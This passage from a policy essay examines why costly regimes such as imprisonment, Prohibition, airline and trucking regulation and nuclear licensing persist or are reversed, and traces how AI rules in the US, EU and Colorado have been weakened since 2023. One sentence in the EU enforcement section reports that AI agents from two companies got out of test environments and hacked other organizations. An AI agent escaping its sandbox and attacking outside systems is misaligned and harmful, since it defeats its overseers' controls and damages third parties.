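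The pattern was different for drug offenses, where admissions fell by 46 percent even though surveys suggest that drug use increased. Admissions fell because police made fewer arrests and courts sent fewer of those arrested to prison. Black Americans were 46 percent less likely to be arrested for a drug offense in 2019 than in 2000, and 53 percent less likely to go to prison after an arrest. Together, these changes reduced their drug admission rate by about 75 percent (0.54 × 0.47 ≈ 0.25).

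Prison admissions followed crime fairly closely, but the number of people in prison didn't. Since 2007 the admission rate has fallen by a third, while the imprisonment rate in state prisons has fallen by only a fifth.

Long sentences can produce this gap. Suppose that each year 100 people enter a state's prisons for two years and 20 enter for thirty years. The prisons hold 200 people on short sentences and 600 on long ones, or 800 in all. If crime and admissions then fall by half, five years later the prisons hold 100 people on short sentences and 550 on long ones, 500 of whom entered before the change. The total has fallen by only 19 percent, and it takes thirty years to fall by half. If sentences also got longer during this period, the gap would widen further.

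Researchers disagree about why governments haven't done more to shorten sentences. Gottschalk emphasizes the groups that gained from the prison boom, as does Joshua Page, who studied California's prison guards' union. Peter Enns thinks politicians were following public opinion, which became more punitive until the mid-1990s and has softened since. Pfaff puts much of the blame on prosecutors, who became more willing to file felony charges, and on politicians' unwillingness to shorten sentences for violence.

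David Dagan and Steven Teles focus more on why reform became possible. They credit conservatives who made reducing imprisonment a matter of conservative principle and then used their political networks to win over legislators.

Beckett lists several reforms that succeeded despite opposition from organized interests, which suggests that those interests are not the main obstacle. California voters approved Proposition 57, which made more nonviolent prisoners eligible for parole, and Proposition 47, although the state's guards' union and most of its district attorneys opposed both. New York closed nine prisons although its officers' union objected. Between 2011 and 2016, at least 22 states closed or announced that they would close a total of 94 prisons and juvenile facilities.

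Guards may also have less to lose from closures now, because staff shortages make it easier to find work at another prison. Heath (2026) reports in *Exclusive-State prisons grew deadlier and more violent amid guard shortage, review finds* that states have struggled for years to hire enough staff, and that New York and Florida have sent National Guard soldiers to fill the gaps.

Interest groups can have an effect without lobbying, however, because some of their members decide individual cases. Beckett and colleagues examined how the justice system handled cases between 2007 and 2014. If officials had shared the attitude behind the new laws, they should have become milder toward nonviolent crime and harsher toward violence. If they were protecting their budgets and authority, they should have become harsher toward both. The researchers found that officials became harsher toward both, even while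 legislatures were reducing penalties for nonviolent crimes.

This is the best evidence for the interest-based explanation, but it can be interpreted in other ways. A Minnesota study attributed the state's growth in prison admissions to defendants having more previous convictions, not to stricter prosecutors or judges. The result is also hard to reconcile with Light and Robey's finding that people arrested for drug offenses became less likely to go to prison, although their study covers a longer period.

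Both studies support Pfaff's view that the system didn't become more lenient toward violence. They don't show that prosecutors were responsible, because judges, sentencing laws and longer criminal records could have had the same effect.

Public opinion explains California's reversal better than interest groups do. Voters passed Proposition 47 with nearly 60 percent of the vote in 2014, then changed their minds and passed Proposition 36 with 68 percent ten years later. Most prosecutors wanted the harsher policy both times, so a change in their views can't explain the different result.

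Conservative support probably affected which bills could pass more than it affected the number of prisoners. Robey, Massoglia and Light (2023), in *A Generational Shift*, found that the incarceration rate of Black men fell by 44 percent between 1999 and 2019, with notable declines in all 50 states. Because those states had very different politics and laws, a shared cause, such as falling crime or fewer drug arrests, fits this pattern better than state reforms do.

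The most likely explanation for the slow decline is therefore that fewer people entered prison as crime fell, while long sentences for violence kept earlier arrivals inside. Few voters or legislators wanted to shorten those sentences.

### Decline without repeal

If that is right, prison numbers could keep falling for years even if legislatures do nothing. Keith Humphreys, a Stanford psychiatry professor, argued this in a 2025 Atlantic article, *America's Incarceration Rate Is About to Fall Off a Cliff*. He expects the prison population to fall from just over 1.2 million at the end of 2023 to about 600,000 within roughly a decade. Many of today's prisoners began offending when crime was much higher. As they finish their sentences, die or grow too old for crime, fewer young offenders will replace them.

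There is good evidence that younger generations get into less trouble. The sociologist Robert Sampson followed more than 1,000 Chicagoans born in the 1980s and 1990s. Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026) reports that, at age 20, those born in the early to mid-1980s were arrested at twice the rate of those born in the mid-1990s. In *When You Were Born Matters More Than You Think*, Sampson found that the difference remained after he accounted for factors such as race, self-control, family income and neighborhood poverty. The United States locked up 75 percent fewer juveniles in 2022 than in 2000, according to The New York Times' *What Happened When America Emptied Its Youth Prisons* (2025).

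Sampson attributes part of the difference to changes in policing, which a new mayor or police chief could reverse. But the younger group was only about half as likely to use a gun, so their behavior seems to have changed too. Crime overall is also low. The murder rate in 2025 was the lowest since the 1950s, and the Manhattan Institute's *Short- and Long-Term Explanations for the New Homicide Decline* lists calmer teenagers and young adults among the long-term causes of the decline.

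Humphreys's timetable looks too fast, though. To reach 600,000 by the end of 2035, the prison population would have to shrink by about 6 percent a year from its 2023 level. It shrank by about 1.6 percent a year between 2013 and 2019, then grew by 2 percent in both 2022 and 2023. In 2023 prisons admitted 19,000 more people than they released, and the number of sentenced prisoners rose in 39 states. Courts were still catching up on cases delayed by the pandemic, which may explain some of the increase.

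Prison and jail populations were fairly steady in the year to early 2026, and the number of people in custody for federal crimes fell by about 10,000, according to Davis Vanguard's *Rapid Expansion of Immigration Detention Reshapes US Carceral System* (2026). Nearly all the growth in confinement came from immigration detention, which rose by about 25,200 people, or 58 percent. The imprisonment rate doesn't count most of these detainees, so it could keep falling while the government locks up more people overall.

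The summary of *The Unheralded End of Mass Incarceration*, by Humphreys, Bushway and Robey (2026), describes the prison population as "plummeting" because of lower crime. That word fits the official figures for 2020 much better than those for the next three years. Still, the prison population could keep falling, but more slowly than forecast. Bushway notes in *The myth of the optimal level of incarceration* (2025) that the fall so far exceeds most projections from ten years earlier. Reason's *Is our age of mass incarceration collapsing?* (2026) reports that researchers think low crime among younger generations could keep reducing prison numbers for two decades. Reaching 600,000 by 2045 would take a decline of about 3.3 percent a year, twice the pace before the pandemic but much easier to imagine.

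A decline of this kind would leave the policies in place. Judges would still have to impose the same mandatory sentences, though on fewer people, and prisons could refill without any new law if crime rose again. A shrinking prison population might also make repeal less likely, because legislators would have less reason to revisit sentences that were costing the state less each year.

A law can also become harsher while its text stays the same. Idaho has treated theft of more than $1,000 as a felony since 1998. Inflation has roughly halved the dollar's value since then, so the law now covers much smaller thefts. Something similar could happen if an AI law required a licence for any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. As computing became cheaper, the law would cover more companies every year unless somebody raised the threshold.

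## Costly regimes that were repealed, and some that were not

The number of people in American prisons fell while most of the sentencing laws that had raised it stayed in force. Governments have sometimes abolished a costly regime outright, in one case during the Great Depression.

### Prohibition and the search for revenue

The national ban on making and selling alcohol, in force from January 1920, was about as hard to repeal as an American law can be. It was part of the Constitution, so repeal needed the approval of two-thirds of each chamber of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and nobody had ever repealed an amendment. Yet Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by December.

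Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *The Price of Prohibition*, argue that tax revenue explains both Prohibition and its repeal. For decades before the First World War, liquor taxes supplied about a third of federal revenue, so Congress could hardly afford a ban, despite pressure from the temperance movement. Revenue from the new income tax then grew from $125 million in 1916 to $360 million in 1917 and $2.3 billion in 1918. Congress proposed Prohibition in December 1917, two months after passing the tax law that produced most of the 1918 increase.

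The Depression cut income tax receipts by 60 percent between 1930 and 1933, after adjusting for prices. The Democrats' 1932 platform called for the repeal of Prohibition to provide "a proper and needed revenue", and liquor taxes rose from 2 percent of federal revenue in 1933 to 9 percent in 1934 and 13 percent by 1936. By comparison, states could save a much smaller share of their budgets by releasing prisoners.

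Congress had to repeal Prohibition to get money from liquor taxes, because it couldn't openly tax liquor while the Constitution banned it. If the ban had merely annoyed people, Congress could have stopped paying for enforcement and left it on the books. Boudreaux and Pritchard point out that several states still had unenforced laws against adultery in 1994.

Prohibition also had few defenders whose income depended on it. Most of its supporters wanted it on moral grounds, and the bootleggers who profited from it could not easily lobby in public. Union leaders supported repeal, as did rich industrialists such as the DuPonts, who hoped liquor taxes would hold down income taxes.

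Boudreaux and Pritchard go too far when they write that the search for revenue, "not any change in the nation's moral sense", drove repeal. A shortage of money in Washington can't by itself persuade three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. *Repeal*, a chapter on how Prohibition ended, also gives weight to changing public opinion, as more people recognized by the late 1920s that the ban couldn't work. Still, few people were calling for outright repeal before 1930. A leader of the repeal campaign in the House said in 1934 that without the revenue argument, repeal would have taken "at least ten years" longer. That seems a fair estimate of the Depression's effect, which was probably more on when Prohibition ended than on whether it did.

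The repeal of Prohibition has lasted over ninety years, although states kept control over where people could buy alcohol, and high taxes continued to discourage drinking. Boudreaux and Pritchard advised opponents of the drug laws to talk about tax revenue too. One important difference they noted is that police forces can keep property they seize from drug dealers, which gives them a financial stake in keeping drugs illegal.

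### Airlines and trucks

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. According to Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989*, it rarely allowed new routes, banned discount fares and quietly protected the established airlines. Moore's *Trucking Deregulation* describes similar rules for trucking. A 1935 law required new trucking companies to get a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), while existing companies could get one automatically if they documented their past service. Railroads had lobbied for the law because trucks were taking their customers.

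The evidence that regulation was costly was unusually good for airlines, because the CAB had no power over flights within a single state. Airlines flying only inside California or Texas could set fares without its permission, and they flew similar aircraft over similar distances to the airlines it regulated. Bailey reports in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that fares were lower by half in states with little regulation. Once low fares appeared in Texas as well as California, it became harder to argue that California's fares were low because good weather and easily filled planes made flights between its big cities cheap to run.

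Few people expected this evidence to matter. Derthick and Quirk (1985) recall in *The Politics of Deregulation* that most political scientists believed in "iron triangles" of agencies, regulated companies and members of Congress, all with a stake in keeping competitors out. The Cato Institute's *What Makes Reform Happen* (1983) describes the gloomy implication that if regulations create their own defenders, reform looks least likely where policy is worst.

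But the triangle broke when the CAB itself began to deregulate. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on airline regulation, organized by his aide Stephen Breyer, which drew attention to a dull subject. In 1977 President Carter put the economist Alfred Kahn in charge of the CAB, and Kahn began loosening its rules. Congress deregulated air cargo that year (TR News, 2018) and passenger flights in 1978. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the organized defenders of regulation had also split, and hardly anyone could have predicted most of the circumstances that helped deregulation.

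McDonnell notes in *What caused airline deregulation* that economists agree less about why regulation ended than about why it began. Bailey, who served on the CAB during these years, gives much of the credit to people with ideas. The airlines may also have had less to defend than it seemed. Unable to compete on price, they spent more on service and wages, which used up much of the gain from high fares, as in Tullock's account of gains that disappear over time.

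That explanation works less well for trucking, where the certificates were still valuable. Many companies had bought them from others and counted them as assets, like the taxi owners in Tullock's transitional gains trap. These companies and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, fought hard but lost because the ICC could issue more certificates without asking Congress. The Cato Institute's *Moving Ahead* describes how the commission loosened several rules in 1979 and a committee set up by its chairman proposed letting new firms into much of the industry.

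The industry's allies in Congress had been able to protect the old system by blocking every bill. Once the commission was dismantling that system itself, blocking bills no longer protected it, and a compromise in law began to look better than whatever the commission might do next. Congress passed the Motor Carrier Act in 1980. The number of interstate trucking firms roughly doubled, from about 16,000 in 1975 to more than 33,000 in 1985, while average rates fell by nearly 20 percent after inflation.

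Now that anyone could get a certificate, the existing ones lost nearly all their value. Congress didn't buy the owners out, though in 1981 it let them deduct the loss from their taxable income over five years. Tullock's trap is therefore weaker than it looks when an official can create more licences, because a licence is a valuable asset only as long as the regulator keeps it scarce.

### Why airline deregulation lasted

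In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they passed, including changes to taxes, farm subsidies and government purchasing. According to Kelman's summary in *How to sustain reforms* (2008), most of these reforms withered, often without a formal repeal. Patashnik calls one form of this "smothering", in which a reform remains in force while later policies defeat its purpose.

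According to Brown University's summary of the book, reforms that last destroy the old arrangement of agencies, committees and lobbies, and give people new reasons to support the change. Airline deregulation did both. Congress abolished the CAB at the end of 1984, so airlines that wanted protection no longer had an agency to ask. New airlines entered, some old ones went bankrupt, and the survivors rebuilt their routes around large hub airports. An airline that had spent heavily on a hub had little interest in getting its 1977 routes back. This is the mechanism Coate and Morris describe, but here investment protected the reform instead of the old policy.

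By contrast, the 1996 farm law failed to wean farmers off subsidies. The farms, the farm lobby and the agriculture committees all remained. When crop prices fell, Congress voted emergency payments within two years and wrote larger subsidies back into law in 2002.

Trucking suggests that deregulation can last without abolishing the agency. The ICC survived until 1995, yet trucking deregulation also lasted. The thousands of firms that had entered the industry, and the customers used to lower rates, may have protected the reform more than any change in government did.

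Airline deregulation also hurt fewer people than opponents had warned. Figures from the Cato Institute, which favored deregulation, show that weekly departures from the smallest airports were virtually unchanged, though many people had expected small towns to lose their flights. Commuter airlines with smaller planes replaced the big carriers. The figures cover only the first couple of years. Van Doren and Firey (2017) find that policymakers have backslid on some of the era's other reforms. People still complain about airline deregulation, and The Nation (2025) blamed it for crowded planes and stranded passengers, but nearly fifty years later Congress has not brought back fare regulation.

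### American nuclear licensing

The United States has been loosening its rules for nuclear reactors since 2019 but still requires licences, so this is a revision rather than a repeal.

The rules had built up over time. In 1957 Congress set up an expert committee to review reactor safety. In the 1970s regulators adopted the principle that people's exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is below the legal limit. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, regulators demanded changes to reactors that were already running or under construction.

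The second of these could become stricter without anyone rewriting it, because "reasonably achievable" sets no fixed limit at which a company has done enough. Each new way of reducing exposure can therefore become a new expectation.

American reactors became far more expensive to build, but it is much harder to say how much of the increase regulation caused, partly because delays add interest. For example, a builder might borrow at 8 percent to cover $6 billion of labor and materials, spent evenly during construction. If construction takes six years, the total with interest is about $7.6 billion when the reactor opens. If it takes twelve, the total is about $9.9 billion, or 29 percent more.

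An analyst then has to decide why it took twelve years. If a new safety rule forces a redesign and crews stand idle waiting for drawings, the accounts may show only low productivity and high interest, with no mention of the rule. But contractors also make mistakes, so blaming every delay on the regulator would exaggerate regulation's share. Any single percentage for that share depends heavily on how the analyst attributes the delays.

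President Trump's executive order of May 2025 stated that the government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two new ones have entered commercial operation since (POWER, *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*, 2026). Licensing can't be the whole explanation, because utilities had begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed. The order also suggested that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dragged out reviews to collect hourly fees. The NRC does charge these fees, but that doesn't show they were the motive. Strict licensing more plausibly served people who opposed nuclear power, since it gave them many opportunities to delay a plant, and it may have made the public safer.

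Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) traces the revision to 2019, when Congress passed a law requiring the NRC to develop new licensing processes. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 then reduced licensing fees. Trump's order went further, giving the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations and setting an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
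|---|---|
| New licensing framework for all reactor types, known as Part 53 | Final since March 2026 |
| Use of test data from military and Energy Department reactors | Final since October |
| Target of 6, 12 or 18 months for contested hearings | Applies to hearings announced from December 3 |
| Smaller role for the expert safety committee | Due to start on February 1, 2027 |
| End of "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed, apparently not yet final |

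The agency dropped one of its proposals, a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers at hearings, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that contested hearings often took years before the limit. Significant objections by December 17 would stop the change to the safety committee from taking effect on schedule, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

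The radiation proposal is the most contentious. The legal dose limits would stay the same, with stricter precautions as a worker's likely dose approached them (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC expects companies to keep exposure low even without a duty to go below the limits. Critics can reply that, without that duty, companies may let doses rise towards the limits. The Energy Department has already stopped using the old principle.

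Growing demand for electricity, much of it from data centers, helps explain why this is happening now. The NRC has already granted TerraPower a construction permit for an advanced reactor in Wyoming, the first such commercial permit in decades, and approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. But the government is also cutting the agency's staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026) reports plans to remove nearly 200 more positions, and quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell's warning that the most experienced people are the ones leaving. An agency with tight deadlines and too few experts may miss the deadlines or a safety problem.

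It is too early to say whether the revision will last. A later commission could tighten the rules again, though only through the rulemaking process, and the laws of 2019 and 2024 would still apply. The revision's survival may depend largely on whether companies open new reactors at a reasonable price, which would give owners and customers a reason to defend the new rules. If reactors stay as expensive as before, that would suggest licensing was never the main obstacle, and few people would defend the reform when the next accident happens.

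### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany's nuclear exit looks like a temporary safety measure that became permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had eight reactors shut down for three months. It did so without independent advice on whether they were safe, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016). The eight reactors never restarted, and in August a new law closed them permanently and set closing dates for the other nine. The last three shut in April 2023.

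But Germany had decided to leave nuclear power long before. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) sets out the history. A 2002 law gave each reactor a quota of electricity, based on a working life of 32 years, and required it to close when it had used up the quota. The law set no fixed end date. In December 2010 Merkel's government raised the quotas enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average. The law of August 2011 cancelled that extension less than eight months later.

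Whether the moratorium caused the phase-out therefore depends on what the phase-out is compared with. The government took away the right to produce 1,804 terawatt-hours of electricity that the law in force in February 2011 had allowed. The change from the 2002 plan was much smaller. The court found that the nine remaining reactors would in all probability use up their original quotas before their new closing dates. The eight that closed at once had 131 terawatt-hours left, two-thirds of it at the Krümmel plant, and a reactor that had closed earlier had another 99. Companies could transfer part of these amounts to reactors that were still running.

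So the moratorium ended an attempt to postpone a nuclear phase-out that had already been decided. It still mattered because, with 12 more years, many of the reactors would have been running in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off cheap gas. A government facing that crisis with a dozen working reactors might well have kept them. The moratorium also meant that supporters now needed a decision to reopen the eight reactors, whereas before March 2011 opponents had needed one to close them. Supporters had to win that decision in a country that had just watched a nuclear disaster on television.

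The 2010 extension was easier to reverse because operators had had little time to invest after it passed. The court similarly held that the government could cancel the extra quotas without compensation, since the operators couldn't have adjusted their businesses to them in a few months. The government did owe compensation for money operators had spent in reliance on the extension, and for original quotas that two of the companies could no longer use. The court accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German reactors, but held that legislators could respond to a change in how much risk the public would tolerate. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the four operators about €2.4 billion.

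In January 2026 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake that had left the country short of power, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*. Two months later he called the exit "irreversible", according to El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear* (2026).

The obstacle is partly political. Merz's Social Democratic partners oppose nuclear power, and the coalition agreement accepts the exit. ERR's *Merz* explains that reversing it without them would require votes from the far-right AfD, with which Merz refuses to work. Carsten Schneider, the Social Democratic environment minister, argues that wind and solar power are cheaper and produce no radioactive waste. High energy prices since 2022 don't settle the argument, because the loss of Russian gas would have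 raised them anyway.

The other obstacle is physical, and it grows every year as workers dismantle the reactors. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to Merz that restarting the most recently closed ones was still feasible. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that they relied on a study, prepared with a pro-nuclear group, that found up to 14 reactors could run again at a price attractive to investors. But the managers also wrote that the plants' owners have no interest in restarting them under present rules. New small reactors aren't an easy substitute. Experts in the government's own economy ministry doubt they are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026).

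The nuclear exit persists, but nobody has yet shown that it is locked in, which would be true only if restarting the reactors were worth the cost. Restarting them may become less worthwhile with each year of dismantling. If so, even if the exit was a mistake, it would become the right policy because nobody reversed it in time. Elsewhere in Europe, governments are turning back to nuclear power. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) reports that parties favoring nuclear power won Spain's election in November, before Spain had carried out its plan to close its plants.

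### What the cases have in common

| Regime | Who gained from it | Evidence of cost | What changed | Age when reversed | Did the reversal last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Temperance movement, bootleggers | Lost liquor taxes | Income tax receipts collapsed | Almost 14 years | Yes |
| Airline regulation | Established airlines and their staff | Fares about half as high within lightly regulated states | Hearings, new agency leaders | 40 years | Yes |
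| Trucking regulation | Certificate owners, Teamsters | Economists' criticism, later confirmed by falling rates | The regulator loosened its own rules | 45 years | Yes |
| US nuclear licensing | Opponents of new plants, perhaps the public | Few new reactors, but regulation's share is disputed | Demand for power, new laws, a presidential order | Partly reversed after several decades | Too early to say |
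| German nuclear phase-out | People who feared an accident | Disputed | A new government in 2009 | 8 years | No, less than 8 months |

Good evidence that a policy was costly seems to have helped, but it was never enough by itself. Economists had criticized airline regulation for years before 1975. In each of the three lasting reversals, someone in power also had a reason to act soon. Congress needed revenue in 1933, and in the 1970s Kennedy and Carter could offer voters cheaper flights and goods when inflation was high. The policies' defenders were also weaker than they looked, either because they had little money at stake or because the regulator could act without them.

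These are possible conditions for reversal, but the cases don't show how often they are enough. People still write about Prohibition and airline regulation because those regimes ended dramatically. Suppose governments repealed 50 of 1,000 costly regimes, and historians wrote about 20 of those 50 but only 10 of the other 950. Two-thirds of the regimes historians wrote about would have ended in repeal, compared with 5 percent of all the regimes.

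The same conditions may also have been present where costly policies survived. Economists have long agreed about sugar subsidies too, and consumers can see world sugar prices as easily as travelers could see fares in California, yet the subsidies outlasted the era of deregulation. The Depression ended Prohibition, but the recession of 2008 barely reduced imprisonment. To learn which conditions matter, a researcher would have to list costly regimes before knowing whether they lasted, record which had a reforming agency head or a revenue crisis, and then count how many ended.

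## What has happened to AI rules since 2023

Western governments adopted their first broad rules for AI in 2023 and 2024, and more than half of the main ones have already been weakened. Most of the rules are recent enough to follow from the day of adoption, which avoids the bias towards dramatic endings in older case histories.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its strictest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much computing at the time. The department began collecting information in early 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports,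 but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders alone, but this one lasted less than 15 months. Some of its work continued. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to test models, kept working under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2025 the White House rewrote its instructions for federal agencies' own use of AI, but still required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and take extra care with high-impact uses. However, the duty to report, the main burden on private companies, ended.

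The Trump administration also dropped a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most countries. The Commerce Department had issued it in January 2025 and given companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Europe postpones its most expensive duties

The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member country directly. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the bans on certain practices and a duty to train staff in using AI applied from February 2, 2025. Duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed on August 2, 2025.

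The most demanding duties cover "high-risk" systems. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Pala (2026) reports that the member governments adopted it on June 29. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that it took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. The high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for AI used in areas such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

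The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the changes, attributes the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that governments had not yet set up. This is a fairly good reason to wait, since a company can't easily show that it meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. But the delay will have effects after it ends, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of it. Under the old dates, a company that launches a hiring tool in October 2027 would have had to comply. Now it can sell the same tool for years without complying. AI products change quickly, so many of these exemptions may be short, but companies have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid redesigning afterwards.

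The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance will no longer count as a safety component if its failure would not endanger anyone. AI in machinery will come under separate rules, and somewhat larger companies now get concessions that only small ones had before. Companies whose systems were generating images, sound or text before August 2, 2026 got four more months to add machine-readable marks to the output.

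Other changes made the Act stricter. The Commission's AI Office gained power over more systems, including those built into the largest online platforms. Legislators also banned "nudifier" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists these together as the ninth banned practice. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

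Supporters and critics largely agree that the core of the Act is intact. Parliament stresses in its announcement that the main provisions remain. Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The core is probably intact for now, but the high-risk duties have not yet applied to anyone, and legislators could postpone them again.

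### European duties that were already in force

The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when the Omnibus took effect. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Omnibus did not suspend or delay them. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can no longer adopt a formal legal act to approve the code of practice for these models, but companies can still use the code to show that they comply.

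Enforcement became stricter on August 2, 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine the companies that provide these models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since the same day, companies have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. It asked some developers about the safety and security of their models, and more than 30 other companies for the training data summaries they should already have published. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29.

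Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly this month, because their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. The Commission has confirmed only that it has requested information and is studying the replies. Fines could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

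Pressure to treat American companies leniently could still weaken these duties without a change in the law. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants strict enforcement, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

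The duty to train staff fared worse, although it had been in force for nearly 18 months. Companies previously had to ensure that employees knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The official text justifies the change by citing the burden on smaller firms and companies' experience, so in this case having the rule in force gave companies better arguments against it.

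### Colorado replaces a law that never applied

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. Cahill (2026) sets out its terms in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. Companies that made or used AI for important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan or a home, had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Each violation could cost up to $20,000.

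Governor Jared Polis signed the law on May 17, 2024, but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 legislators delayed it to June 30, 2026, under pressure from five other leading Colorado Democrats. One of them was Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official with power to enforce the law.

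xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law violated free speech by forcing the company to change its chatbot's answers, and that key terms were too vague. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Three days later a federal magistrate judge issued an order that halted enforcement. The court hadn't ruled that anything was wrong with the law, however. Mondaq explains that xAI and Weiser had both asked for the order.

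Legislators introduced a replacement on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No new duty, but older anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Managing risk | Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Dropped |
| Reporting problems to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
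| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | In any system meant to interact with consumers | Only if AI materially influences an important decision |
| Explaining a decision that goes against someone | Detailed reasons and data sources | Plain description within 30 days, with more on request |
| Correcting data and getting human review | Kept in both | Review only where commercially reasonable |
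| Developers' information for their business customers | Included testing methods and discrimination risks | Uses, limits and types of training data |

The new law also has a longer list of exclusions. The National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) mentions fraud prevention, cybersecurity and advertising, as long as they don't materially influence the decisions the law covers. But Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) warns that some of the remaining duties may be harder to carry out, because they apply to individual decisions. The law also cancels contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's discriminatory use of AI.

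Some companies had already built compliance programs around the old law's impact assessments. They had spent money to comply with the law, whereas the firm in Coate and Morris's model invests to earn a profit. Because they had already spent that money, they had less to gain from repeal, but they also had little reason to fight it. Companies that sell assessments would have had a reason to fight it, but the law never applied long enough to give them a steady market.

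Enforcement may not start on January 1 either. The April order also covers the replacement law, and it bars Weiser from enforcing it until two weeks after the court rules on a motion from xAI. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to file that motion, and the state had not adopted them as of late October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups were asking Weiser to revisit the proposed rules and complaining about the tight timetable.

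### Washington tries to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate considered a version that tied the moratorium to federal money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it.

Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. An order can't repeal a state law, so this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money. The department's intervention in Colorado followed from the order. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration made a new proposal aimed at state AI laws and again used Colorado's as an example, although the state had already repealed it.

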